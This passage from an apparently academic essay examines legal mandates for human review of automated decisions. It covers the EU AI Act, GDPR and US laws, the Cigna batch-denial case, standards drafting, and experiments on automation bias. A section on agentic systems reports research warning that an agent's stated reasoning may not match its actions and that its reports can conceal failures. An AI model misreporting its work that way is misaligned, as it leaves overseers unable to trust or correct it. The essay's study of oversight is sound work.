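As passed, Colorado's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act required organisations to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. Someone who received an unfavourable decision could appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The legislature reopened the Act and postponed it in 2025, before it took effect, so the original text is a better guide to how lawmakers can draft an oversight duty than to what a Colorado employer must do today.

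Under the Act, an organisation was presumed to have used reasonable care if it complied with more specific duties, such as having a risk management policy and completing impact assessments. The state could rebut the presumption with other evidence. Colorado's legislators gave these measures legal weight from the beginning, without the decades it took American judges to start treating employers' policies as evidence of fair treatment.

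### How the laws compare

| Law | The human's role | Must anyone measure what reviewers catch? | Who checks | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent, trained overseers with authority and support, using a system they can understand, override and stop | No; providers must report the accuracy of the system, not of its reviewers | Usually the provider before sale, then national authorities or, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | The Act gives individuals no claim for damages, but they can complain to an authority |
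| GDPR, Article 22 | Involvement takes the decision outside the article; otherwise people can usually request human intervention | No | Data protection authorities | The person affected |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement, which ministers can define further; otherwise human intervention on request | No | The data protection regulator | The person affected |
| California's regulations | Someone who can interpret the output, analyses it with other information and can change the decision | No | The state privacy agency and the attorney general | No private claim under these rules |
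| Colorado's 2024 Act, as passed | Human review on appeal, if technically feasible | No; organisations had to check systems yearly for discrimination | The attorney general | No private claim under the Act |

All five laws are ambiguous about how good a review has to be and emphasise procedure over results, two features that Edelman and colleagues linked to symbolic structures. None of the laws requires an organisation to know its catch rate.

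Under the GDPR and the Californian regulations, a lender whose reviewer counts as involved no longer has to meet the duties on automated decisions. This exemption gives lenders an incentive that employers did not have under American employment law, where a company with a grievance procedure still had to obey the ban on discrimination. The theory would therefore predict more nominal reviewers under the GDPR and the Californian regulations than under the AI Act, where adding a reviewer does not change a system's classification. The state's definition should limit the number in California if officials check all three parts of it.

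Within the AI Act, the duties about awareness and training seem the most likely to end in symbolic compliance, because a warning and a certificate are easy to provide and hard to challenge. Authority to override is easier to test, because an inspector can ask the reviewer to grant a claim that the model would reject and see whether the payment goes out. A demanding regulator can also cite the word "effectively" in Article 14 as a basis for asking about results.

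Enforcement could be stronger than it was in the early years of American civil rights law. A company that breaches the AI Act's oversight duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. Each member state decides whether and how heavily to fine its own public bodies, so a benefits agency may face less pressure than a bank. Authorities also have investigative powers that a dismissed employee bringing a civil rights claim never had. For the systems it supervises, the European Union's AI Office can inspect premises, question staff and order a company to give access to its AI.

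Individuals have less power than regulators. The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, and its revised product liability rules cover injury and damage to property or data, but not the loss of a benefit that someone should have received. People can sue under the GDPR, but regulators will probably have more influence than private lawsuits over what counts as adequate review under the AI Act, at least at first.

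## How professionals, vendors and standards bodies define the reviewer's job

Several groups interpret and apply a human oversight mandate before it affects a reviewer's work. Lawyers tell the organisation what the statute requires. Compliance staff turn this advice into a policy, and a software supplier builds a screen to match. Some companies also have a responsible-AI team, which tries to keep their systems fair, safe and explainable, and others hire consultants.

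Suppose the invented benefits agency is preparing for the AI Act's rule that overseers must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Its lawyer advises it to name an overseer and keep proof of the person's training. The compliance officer writes a role description that lets the overseer depart from the model's recommendation, and buys an online course. The supplier adds "confirm" and "override" buttons and a log of which one the reviewer presses.

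All three advisers did reasonable work, but each left out part of the duty. The lawyer treated competence as training, which is easier to prove. The role description gives the reviewer authority, but the agency's payment rules still require a manager to sign every grant. The screen lets the reviewer confirm a refusal with one click but requires a written justification to override it. Nobody has decided how many cases a person can properly check in a day, because each adviser could finish their task without raising the question.

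### Doctors' sign-off on insurance denials at Cigna

American health insurers had to involve human reviewers long before the current laws on AI. Many states require an insurer's medical directors, the doctors it employs to judge claims, to review patients' files. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported that Cigna's doctors were rejecting claims without opening the files. Their investigation, for the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, used internal documents and interviews with former executives.

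The process relied on a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. According to the summary in Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023), the software compared the test or treatment on a claim with those Cigna considered acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. It flagged claims that did not match, and a doctor signed off the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit," and said that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

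Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, an account of the investigation in the trade publication Becker's Payer Issues. At that rate, 300,000 claims take 100 hours, or about two and a half hours per working day over the two months, shared among all the doctors who signed. The benefits agency's reviewer, at 72 seconds a case, would need 6,000 hours for the same number.

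These figures do not show how many of the denials were wrong. Former employees said the list concentrated on tests and treatments that typically cost a few hundred dollars. If a health plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, reading the file may not change the result. But a doctor who does not open the file cannot notice that someone entered the wrong diagnosis code, or that this patient had an unusual need for the test. A low number of appeals would not prove that the denials were right either, because, according to the former employees, Cigna knew that many patients would pay the bill to avoid the trouble of appealing.

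A former Cigna official who helped conceive the process told ProPublica that, before the company adopted it, the team thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone" and sent the idea to the legal department, which "sent it back saying it was OK". This is one person's recollection, and it does not explain the lawyers' reasons. If it is accurate, company lawyers decided what could count as a doctor's review more than a decade before the public heard about it. Insurance executives said similar systems had existed in various forms throughout the industry.

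Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. Quick payment benefits patients and their doctors, but it does not explain what a medical director adds to the refusals. Unlike many nominal reviewers, the doctors at Cigna had the expertise to judge a claim, but that expertise was of little use if they did not look at the evidence.

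Patients brought a class action against Cigna in a California federal court in 2023. They accused the company of falsely stating in its policies that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna replied that the lawsuits rested on "a fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

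The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the specific plan terms that entitled them to payment, as Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* explains. The order let some patients pursue claims for unfair competition and for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in the interests of the plan's members. Courthouse News Service's *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge relied on Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

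A written procedure usually helped the employer in the employment cases, but Cigna's written promise of a doctor's judgement gave patients a reason to sue, because they could allege that the company had broken it. The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the court has not decided how PxDx worked or whether signing in batches counts as a medical review. In August 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence. Their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and that its witnesses would testify only once for this case and a similar one in Connecticut.

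A witness submitted the ProPublica article to North Dakota's legislature in March 2025 as testimony on a bill. In California, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let AI, an algorithm or another software tool deny care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified professional must decide, after considering the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Under this wording, an insurer would find it hard to defend a denial that nobody had read. But the Act sets no minimum time for a review, and federal law largely prevents states from applying such rules to health plans that employers fund themselves.

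### What responsible-AI teams have the power to do

Researchers know little about how company lawyers and compliance officers interpret their duties on AI. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies published up to August 2025 and found that they concentrate on engineers, responsible-AI specialists and designers. They call for more research on legal, compliance and procurement staff. These staff probably have the most influence over an oversight policy.

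The studies mainly report what practitioners told researchers. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants. Only two studies used controlled experiments. Most participants worked in Western countries, and the review excluded studies only about public bodies. The review is therefore better evidence about the companies that build AI than about a benefits agency that uses it.

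According to these studies, responsible-AI work has become much more formal. Before about 2023, bias testing often depended on individual employees who cared about it. Later studies describe specialist roles, required checklists, internal audits and oversight committees. Some companies now judge certain employees partly on the quality of their documentation.

Authority and resources are still scarce. More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave responsible-AI work less priority than developing and selling AI. Staff often had to fit their checks into a product team's timetable, and some said they could make only superficial checks. Managers resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Review boards that could bring in outside experts were rare, and those that existed often lacked clear authority. A few studies in finance, recruitment and health care found that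 organisations formally required fairness testing but seldom assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

Some of the law's purpose is also lost in communication between professions. Compliance staff and product managers said they felt unprepared to turn general goals into instructions engineers could follow, while engineers struggled to explain test results to compliance staff. In one of the studies, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. A manager who saw only the resulting report might think the testing had been thorough.

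Deng and colleagues cite Edelman and Waldman on symbolic compliance and warn that similar dynamics "may already be emerging" in responsible-AI work. Their tentative wording is justified. Practitioners repeatedly said they feared their work would become a box-ticking exercise, but people in most jobs want more time and staff, and interviews cannot establish whether the products harmed anyone as a result. The review also covers responsible-AI work in general, so it does not show how well people review a model's individual decisions.

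Regulation can also strengthen these teams. Practitioners told researchers that they used the risk of breaking the law to win money and support, sometimes before the law had taken effect. Others argued that responsible AI would protect the company's reputation and long-term profits. That argument is an example of managerialization and, like the business case for diversity, gives executives little reason to pay for a review that protects only the people affected. A team that cites an oversight mandate might get more reviewers or more paperwork, depending on what its managers expect regulators to check.

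### Turning the duty into checks and products

To show compliance, a company needs a list of things an assessor can check. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) compiles such a list from the Act, technical standards, audit manuals and academic research. It separates tests, which measure how a system behaves, from controls, which are safeguards such as procedures and documents.

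All seven of their methods for checking human oversight are controls. An assessor would confirm, for example, that a person can take over from the system at any time, that the organisation has documented its oversight arrangements, and that secure logs record what the system did. Three of the seven concern users' consent and preferences, which have little to do with catching errors. Five of the seven methods for checking technical robustness are tests, such as subjecting the system to extreme loads or having experts attack it. An assessor using the list would measure how the software fails, but not how often the person supervising it notices the failures.

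Buscemi and colleagues do not present their list of controls as complete or compulsory. One control is to assess whether operators "are able to supervise" the system and intervene. This could be demanding if the assessor gave operators some faulty outputs to find, but an assessor could also carry it out by reading the role description and trying the override button. A company choosing for itself would probably prefer the second method because it is cheaper and produces a clear answer.

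Some vendors present human oversight as one of the simpler duties in the Act. Marketing material from Tech Jack Solutions marks Article 14 "Self-assessable now", along with risk management and technical documentation. For the accuracy requirement, it warns customers that future standards may change the method. It also told them that the August 2026 deadline was "real, confirmed, and not moving", but the EU later postponed it. The vendor may have been exaggerating, as personnel writers did about the danger of wrongful discharge lawsuits, or it may simply have misjudged the politics. Its material shows how vendors sell oversight but provides little evidence of what customers do after they buy.

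Professional associations offer more careful advice, but it can still leave out how well oversight works. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers that helps write technical standards, lists four tasks for deployers of medical AI: follow the instructions for use, implement the oversight measures, ensure that the input data are suitable, and suspend the system if a risk or malfunction arises. All four are useful, but a hospital could do the first three without knowing how many of the system's errors its doctors miss, and it can suspend a malfunctioning system only if someone notices the malfunction. VDE also says that a forthcoming European standard will help readers comply with the oversight requirements.

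### Who writes the European standards

Since 1985, European product law has left legislators to set general requirements and private standards bodies to work out the technical details. In 2023, the European Commission formally asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards to support the AI Act, and in 2025 it replaced that request with an amended one. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas that the standards must cover, including human oversight. When a standard is ready, the Commission assesses it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that providers who follow the standard have systems that meet the duties it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

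A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards, and experts join it through their national standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that large technology companies dominated the committee. In reply, the European Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It also argued that industry should have a central role because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards.

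Readers cannot tell from a head count who drafts the text or has time to attend every meeting. The European trade union confederation leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness, and a small-business organisation runs the working group on risk management and quality management. But groups like these have told the Commission that long procedures and the cost of taking part make it hard to participate. The trade union confederation receives about €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, only part of which concerns AI.

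Outsiders can hardly check the balance. The committee's membership list names the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. When the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the complaint, it noted that the Commission had said the committee could not share its minutes with the public because of data protection and copyright. The inquiry ended in November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. It also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

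Some hoped that following ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, would satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system. The Commission has already rejected it for that purpose, partly because the standard and the Act use "risk" differently. ISO's management standards generally define risk in relation to an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act addresses danger to people's health, safety and rights. Waldman had found the same confusion among privacy professionals, but here a regulator noticed it before the industry's version became law.

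### The draft standard on human oversight

The draft standard prEN 18229-1 originally covered human oversight along with logging and transparency, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia. The committee has since given human oversight its own draft, prEN 18229-3, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists part 1 as a draft on logging alone. DIN, the German national standards body, published the human oversight draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

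DIN's published table of contents goes further than Buscemi and colleagues' list of controls. It has sections on the time a person has to react, on overload, and on situations in which nobody could intervene quickly enough. It treats reviewing decisions afterwards, responding to alerts and monitoring continuously as separate kinds of oversight. It also lists specifications for overriding and reversing an output, and for training material. One section covers making overseers aware of automation bias, and the next covers testing for it.

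Much will depend on the final text. A rule on overload could require the provider to work out how many cases a person can check in an hour, or only to mention the problem in the instructions. A test for automation bias could measure how many planted errors typical users catch, or only record whether users say they feel confident enough to disagree. The first version of each would help the benefits agency's reviewer much more, but a provider could cite either as evidence that it had dealt with the subject.

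The Commission's criteria may also limit what the standard can require. Under the checklist it uses to assess drafts, requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's "competence or resources". This makes sense for a product standard, since a laboratory can test a machine without inspecting the factory's staffing. But human oversight depends on the reviewer's time as well as the product's design. A well-designed screen helps a reviewer who has ten minutes a case, but may make little difference to one who has 72 seconds.

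According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The Commission's request covers the provider's duties, including those under Article 14, but not the deployer's duties under Article 26. The agency could therefore buy a system that fully meets the standard and still break the law by giving its reviewer 400 cases a day. Its managers might not realise this if the supplier advertised the system as compliant with the Act's rules on human oversight.

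A separate international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, will offer guidance on human oversight. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) shows that it was also still a draft, open for comment until February 2026. Guidance usually contains recommendations, which an organisation can adapt or ignore. The standard would not bring a presumption of conformity unless the Commission accepted it for that purpose, but it could still influence what consultants recommend and what organisations outside Europe regard as normal practice.

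### Deference before any court has ruled

The presumption of conformity could bring deference into AI law much faster than it came into American employment law. Suppose the final standard accepts a warning about automation bias and a written test report, whatever the result. For most high-risk uses, a provider could add the warning, write the report, assess its own system against the standard and start selling. According to the Commission's FAQ, the presumption "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities to disprove conformity". An authority that suspected the warning was useless would then have to prove it, mostly with evidence that the provider and its customers hold.

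This has not happened yet, because the standard on human oversight is not finished. Authorities will be able to challenge the presumption, and the Act lets them act against a system that complies with all the rules but still endangers people. EU governments and the European Parliament can also object to a standard after the Commission cites it. American employees had no comparable way to challenge the personnel profession's idea of a good grievance procedure before judges began to rely on it.

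Supporters of standards can also reply that the law is much harder to enforce without them. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight, and every provider can interpret that word to suit its own product. Under the Commission's checklist, a standard's requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and other people should be able to reproduce its tests. Such a standard might require the provider to plant a fixed share of errors among ordinary cases, have people with typical training review them at a realistic speed, and publish the catch rate. An authority could repeat the test and compare products. The presumption of conformity would then depend on a measured result, and a provider with a poor review screen would have difficulty claiming it.

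A precise standard could also come too early, before anyone knows which measures work. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, argue that some legal uncertainty is useful because it gives regulators, companies and others room to work out what an abstract duty means in practice. They see legal certainty as the long-term aim but warn against deciding the question too soon. But companies may settle on their own reading before a regulator acts, a drawback Waldman saw in the GDPR.

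CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets a delayed AI standard skip its final vote if the public consultation goes well. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members feared that skipping the vote would undermine consensus. The procedure does not apply automatically, and the quality management standard went to a formal vote. But if CEN and CENELEC use it for human oversight, they will publish the standard first and address comments from the consultation in the next version. A trade union that asked for a limit on caseloads might then have to wait for that version while providers design their products around a standard without a limit.

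## Why an appointed reviewer may catch few errors

Suppose the invented benefits agency wants its review to work. It trains its reviewer well and lets the reviewer grant claims without a manager's signature. Its supplier also improves the model, so that 3 per cent of the recommended refusals are wrong instead of 5 per cent. The reviewer still has 72 seconds for each of the day's 400 recommended refusals. Twelve of them are now wrong, or about one every 40 minutes. Nobody at the agency is trying to evade the law, but the reviewer could easily miss most of the 12.

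### Following the machine's advice

A reviewer affected by automation bias may approve a wrong recommendation even when the file contains evidence against it. Psychologists call this a commission error. In an omission error, the person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. The agency's reviewer sees only claims that the model recommends refusing, so commission errors are the main danger.

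In a laboratory test published in 2023, researchers at Peking University Third Hospital asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn knee ligament on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, at least two weeks apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, but they still made 290 errors with its help. In 132 of these (45.5 per cent), the AI was wrong and the same clinician had read the scan correctly without it. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias.

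That percentage differs from the share of wrong advice that the clinicians accepted, which can be roughly calculated from the study's detailed results. The AI was wrong in about 9 per cent of the 8,000 readings, and the clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in about 67 per cent of those, which is their catch rate. Without the AI's advice, they had been right about the same scans 77 per cent of the time, so the wrong advice did harm. Some of the 132 errors may also be ordinary inconsistency, since people sometimes change their minds about a difficult scan.

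Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes and told them not to rely on it completely. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. "The mistakes of the AI are obvious," one said. If the agency asked its reviewer how often they follow wrong advice, it probably would not get an accurate answer.

Wrong advice had a much larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced,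 accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. The clinicians in the knee study may have done better partly because their screen showed the AI's confidence in each diagnosis.

The AI Act relies to some extent on people being aware of automation bias, but a warning may not change what they do. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some participants decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned participants who had the second AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but these participants followed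 its advice just as often as the other group followed the fair AI.

However, the researchers paid participants according to how well the chosen applicant performed, and the discriminatory AI predicted performance slightly better than the fair one. Some participants may therefore have followed the discriminatory AI out of self-interest rather than automation bias. Employers who pay recruiters a bonus for successful hires would create the same incentive.

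### Too little time and too little information

In 72 seconds, the agency's reviewer can read the model's recommendation and a short summary, but can hardly compare a claimant's bank statements with their tenancy agreement. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites earlier studies which found that people may rely more on a system's advice when they are short of time or the task is complex.

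Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, observed how people cope with too many cases. They gave small groups of computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred other approaches, such as concentrating on borderline marks or on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Concentrating on borderline marks is a sensible use of limited time, but a reviewer who picks the enjoyable cases may miss errors in the rest. The workshops were meant to help design better screens, so they provide evidence of how people approach the task, not of how many errors they catch.

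No single minimum time would suit every kind of review. With the AI, the clinicians in the knee study became more accurate even though their average time per scan fell from 14 seconds to 9.4. A specialist can recognise a torn ligament almost at a glance, but a benefits claim may contain several documents that contradict one another. The 1.2 seconds Cigna spent on each denial would be too short for either.

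More time helps only if the reviewer has something to check the recommendation against. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people are more likely to defer to an AI's output when it is difficult to verify independently. The agency could ask its supplier to display the model's reasons for each refusal. But if the model has misread a payslip, its reasons will probably contain the same mistake, and the reviewer will need to see the payslip to notice it.

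Jabbour and colleagues studied 572 clinicians in 13 American states to test whether an AI's explanations improve their accuracy. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the clinicians judged nine written cases of hospital patients. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy to 61.7 per cent. When the AI also explained its predictions, their accuracy was 63.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, according to AuntMinnie's report.

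Some errors cannot be seen in any single case. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened candidates for 16 occupations. In each round they read five résumés, saw a simulated AI's recommendations, and chose three people to interview. Participants selected white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured a racial group, they favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. Under certain conditions, even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant did so.

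The researchers had made the candidates similarly well qualified, so a participant who accepted the AI's choice was not picking someone obviously worse. The discrimination appeared only when the researchers counted many decisions together. A recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time could review each one carefully and never notice that the system prefers white applicants. To find this kind of error, someone at the company would have to compare outcomes across groups.

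Participants who took a test of unconscious bias before screening were 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit stereotypes about race and status. This is a better result than Gaudeul and colleagues found for warnings. But participants took the test in the same session as the screening, so a yearly training course might have less effect.

### Workers who corrected a faulty score

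The best-known evidence that reviewers can correct an algorithm is the older field study by De-Arteaga and colleagues. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help its child-welfare hotline staff decide which reports to investigate. The tool gave each report a score from 1 to 20, based on official records about the family. If it predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to leave home, it labelled the investigation mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

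The county later discovered that a technical fault had corrupted some of the data, so workers had seen wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the workers did. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15 that was too low, workers sent almost 60 per cent of the reports for investigation, compared with about 30 per cent of other reports with the same displayed scores. They seem to have noticed many children whose risk the tool had underestimated. The social workers who visited the families also opened a case for more than half of the reports with underestimated scores in this range, but for only 15 per cent of the others.

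It was less clear that workers noticed scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Workers investigated 66 per cent of the reports that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They declined to investigate the other 43 per cent of these mistaken cases, although this meant asking a supervisor.

De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the result partly to the workers' access to information. The workers had heard the call, which the tool had not used, and could look up the family's records in a separate database that the fault had not affected. They also had time to do so, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Because the researchers were studying past decisions, they could not test which of these conditions mattered most. The study also concerns errors in the tool's data. If the records had been correct but the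 model had produced the wrong output from them, the workers might have found the error harder to recognise.

The benefits agency could copy much of this. It could give its reviewer the claimant's original documents and a way to call the claimant, but the reviewer would need a much smaller caseload to use either.

### Losing practice and attention

The hotline workers' experience may be hard to replace. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool was in use would do as well, since they would have less practice interpreting the records themselves. In the benefits agency, the first reviewer may have spent ten years deciding claims. A successor who has only seen claims with a recommendation attached might not know what a careful decision involves.

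In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and so is less prepared to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI has the same effect on its overseers. It cites research linking prolonged AI use to weaker critical thinking, lost skills and less vigilance. It is a position paper that relies on other people's studies, some of them preliminary, so it does not establish how quickly reviewers would start to miss more errors. An organisation could slow the loss of skill by having reviewers regularly decide some cases without the AI.

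Even a skilled reviewer will find it hard to stay alert when nearly every decision they review is correct. At a 3 per cent error rate, a reviewer who approves all 400 refusals without reading them is right 97 per cent of the time. Careful reading usually leads to the same conclusion as a glance, so the reviewer learns from experience to see it as unnecessary.

As a result, a better model may not lead to better decisions. Suppose that when 20 of the 400 refusals were wrong, the reviewer expected mistakes and caught ten. With a better model, only 12 are wrong, but the reviewer relaxes and catches two. Ten wrong refusals go out each day in both cases.

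Most experiments do not reproduce these conditions. In the mammogram study, 30 per cent of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and the AI in the knee study was wrong about 9 per cent of the time. Participants also knew that researchers were studying them. Their catch rates may therefore be higher than those of a reviewer who has worked unobserved for two years and seen one error an hour.

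### What an override costs the reviewer

Disagreeing with the AI usually takes more effort than agreeing. RSNA's *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading* describes a study of knee arthritis in which the software had already filled in the AI's grade, so accepting it was easiest. The AI improved accuracy overall, but the researchers saw automation bias in about a third of the inaccurate grades that followed a wrong suggestion.

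The workload can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing, even if no manager intends it to. If the agency's reviewer spends ten minutes investigating a suspicious refusal, that uses up the time for eight other cases. A reviewer who has to clear the queue by the end of the day will learn to ignore some suspicions. A manager who questions every override adds to the pressure not to disagree.

The hotline workers often overrode the tool even though they needed a supervisor's approval, so such an obstacle does not always stop people. Much may depend on whether the supervisor usually agrees. Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 volunteers from among the professionals in their experiment. They found that these professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The sample is small,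 and an experiment cannot easily reproduce the fear of annoying a manager, so researchers have better evidence about automation bias than about penalties.

### Overseeing agents that take many steps

An AI agent makes the reviewer's job harder because the reviewer has to judge the agent's steps as well as its final output. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its model with an agent that requests records, works out the claimant's income, applies the rules and drafts the letter, in 30 steps per claim. The 400 claims now involve 12,000 steps a day, which leaves the reviewer 2.4 seconds per step. If the agent gets 999 of every 1,000 steps right, and a single wrong step makes a decision wrong, about 3 per cent of the decisions will be wrong (1 − 0.999^30 ≈ 0.03).

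Later steps can also look correct despite an early mistake. If the agent treats a one-off payment as monthly income, it may still apply every rule properly and write a clear, consistent letter refusing the claim. A reviewer who reads only the letter has no reason to suspect an error.

Many agents ask their user for permission before taking certain actions. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users receive so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. They also warn that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what led to its actions, and that its reports can conceal failures. A reviewer who reads the agent's account without checking the work may therefore miss errors.

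Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise agents that write code. The developers did much of this supervision before the agent started, by restricting what it could do, agreeing on a plan with it, and dividing large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative.

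Many developers took shortcuts when checking the agent's finished work. They assumed it had followed the agreed plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed its summary for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One developer, who had released software in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Asking the agent to correct a mistake created more work, because the agent might change other parts of the code and the developer would have to review everything again.

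Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Some can work well. Thorough tests may find faults that a tired person would miss, if a competent person has checked the tests. Similarly, the agency could have software verify every calculation, which would catch arithmetic errors but not a misread document. Some developers were much stricter when the code mattered, and one who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line.

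The interviews do not show how many errors the developers missed. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks. But they understood the technology and could usually run the code to see whether it worked. A benefits reviewer has neither advantage, so the same shortcuts would probably be riskier in the agency.

The developers' preparation also prevents errors that a catch rate doesn't count. If a developer forbids an agent to delete files, a reviewer has no wrongful deletions to find. The agency could likewise require its agent to stop whenever two documents list different incomes for a claimant. The reviewer would then have fewer cases and a specific question to answer.

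### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

If the AI is right more often than the reviewer, frequent overriding could increase the number of errors. Of the agency's 400 refusals, 12 are wrong and 388 are right. If the reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong refusals and wrongly reverses a share *f* of the correct ones, the review reduces errors only if 12*c* is greater than 388*f*. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong refusals corrects six, but wrongly reversing only about 1.5 per cent of the correct ones would cancel that gain.

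People sometimes reject good advice. In a randomised experiment, caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles answered difficult questions of the kind they might get at work. Without help, they answered 49 per cent correctly. With suggestions from a chatbot that was 96 to 100 per cent accurate, they improved by 27 percentage points, to about 76 per cent. They would have scored much higher if they had accepted every suggestion.

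*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians made even less use of good advice. Fifty physicians worked through written cases. Those who could consult a large language model scored 76 per cent, and those who could not scored 74. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Gaudeul and colleagues also found that some people overrode the fair AI in ways that suited their own prejudices, so a reviewer can introduce discrimination as well as prevent it.

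These results are a good argument against judging reviewers by how often they override the AI. But a person who is less accurate than an AI overall can still correct it if they make different mistakes. In the knee study, the AI alone was right about 91 per cent of the time and the clinicians alone about 87 per cent, but the clinicians with the AI reached 96 per cent. The hotline workers could correct the county's tool because they had information it lacked, and they would have had it even if the tool usually predicted risk better than they did.

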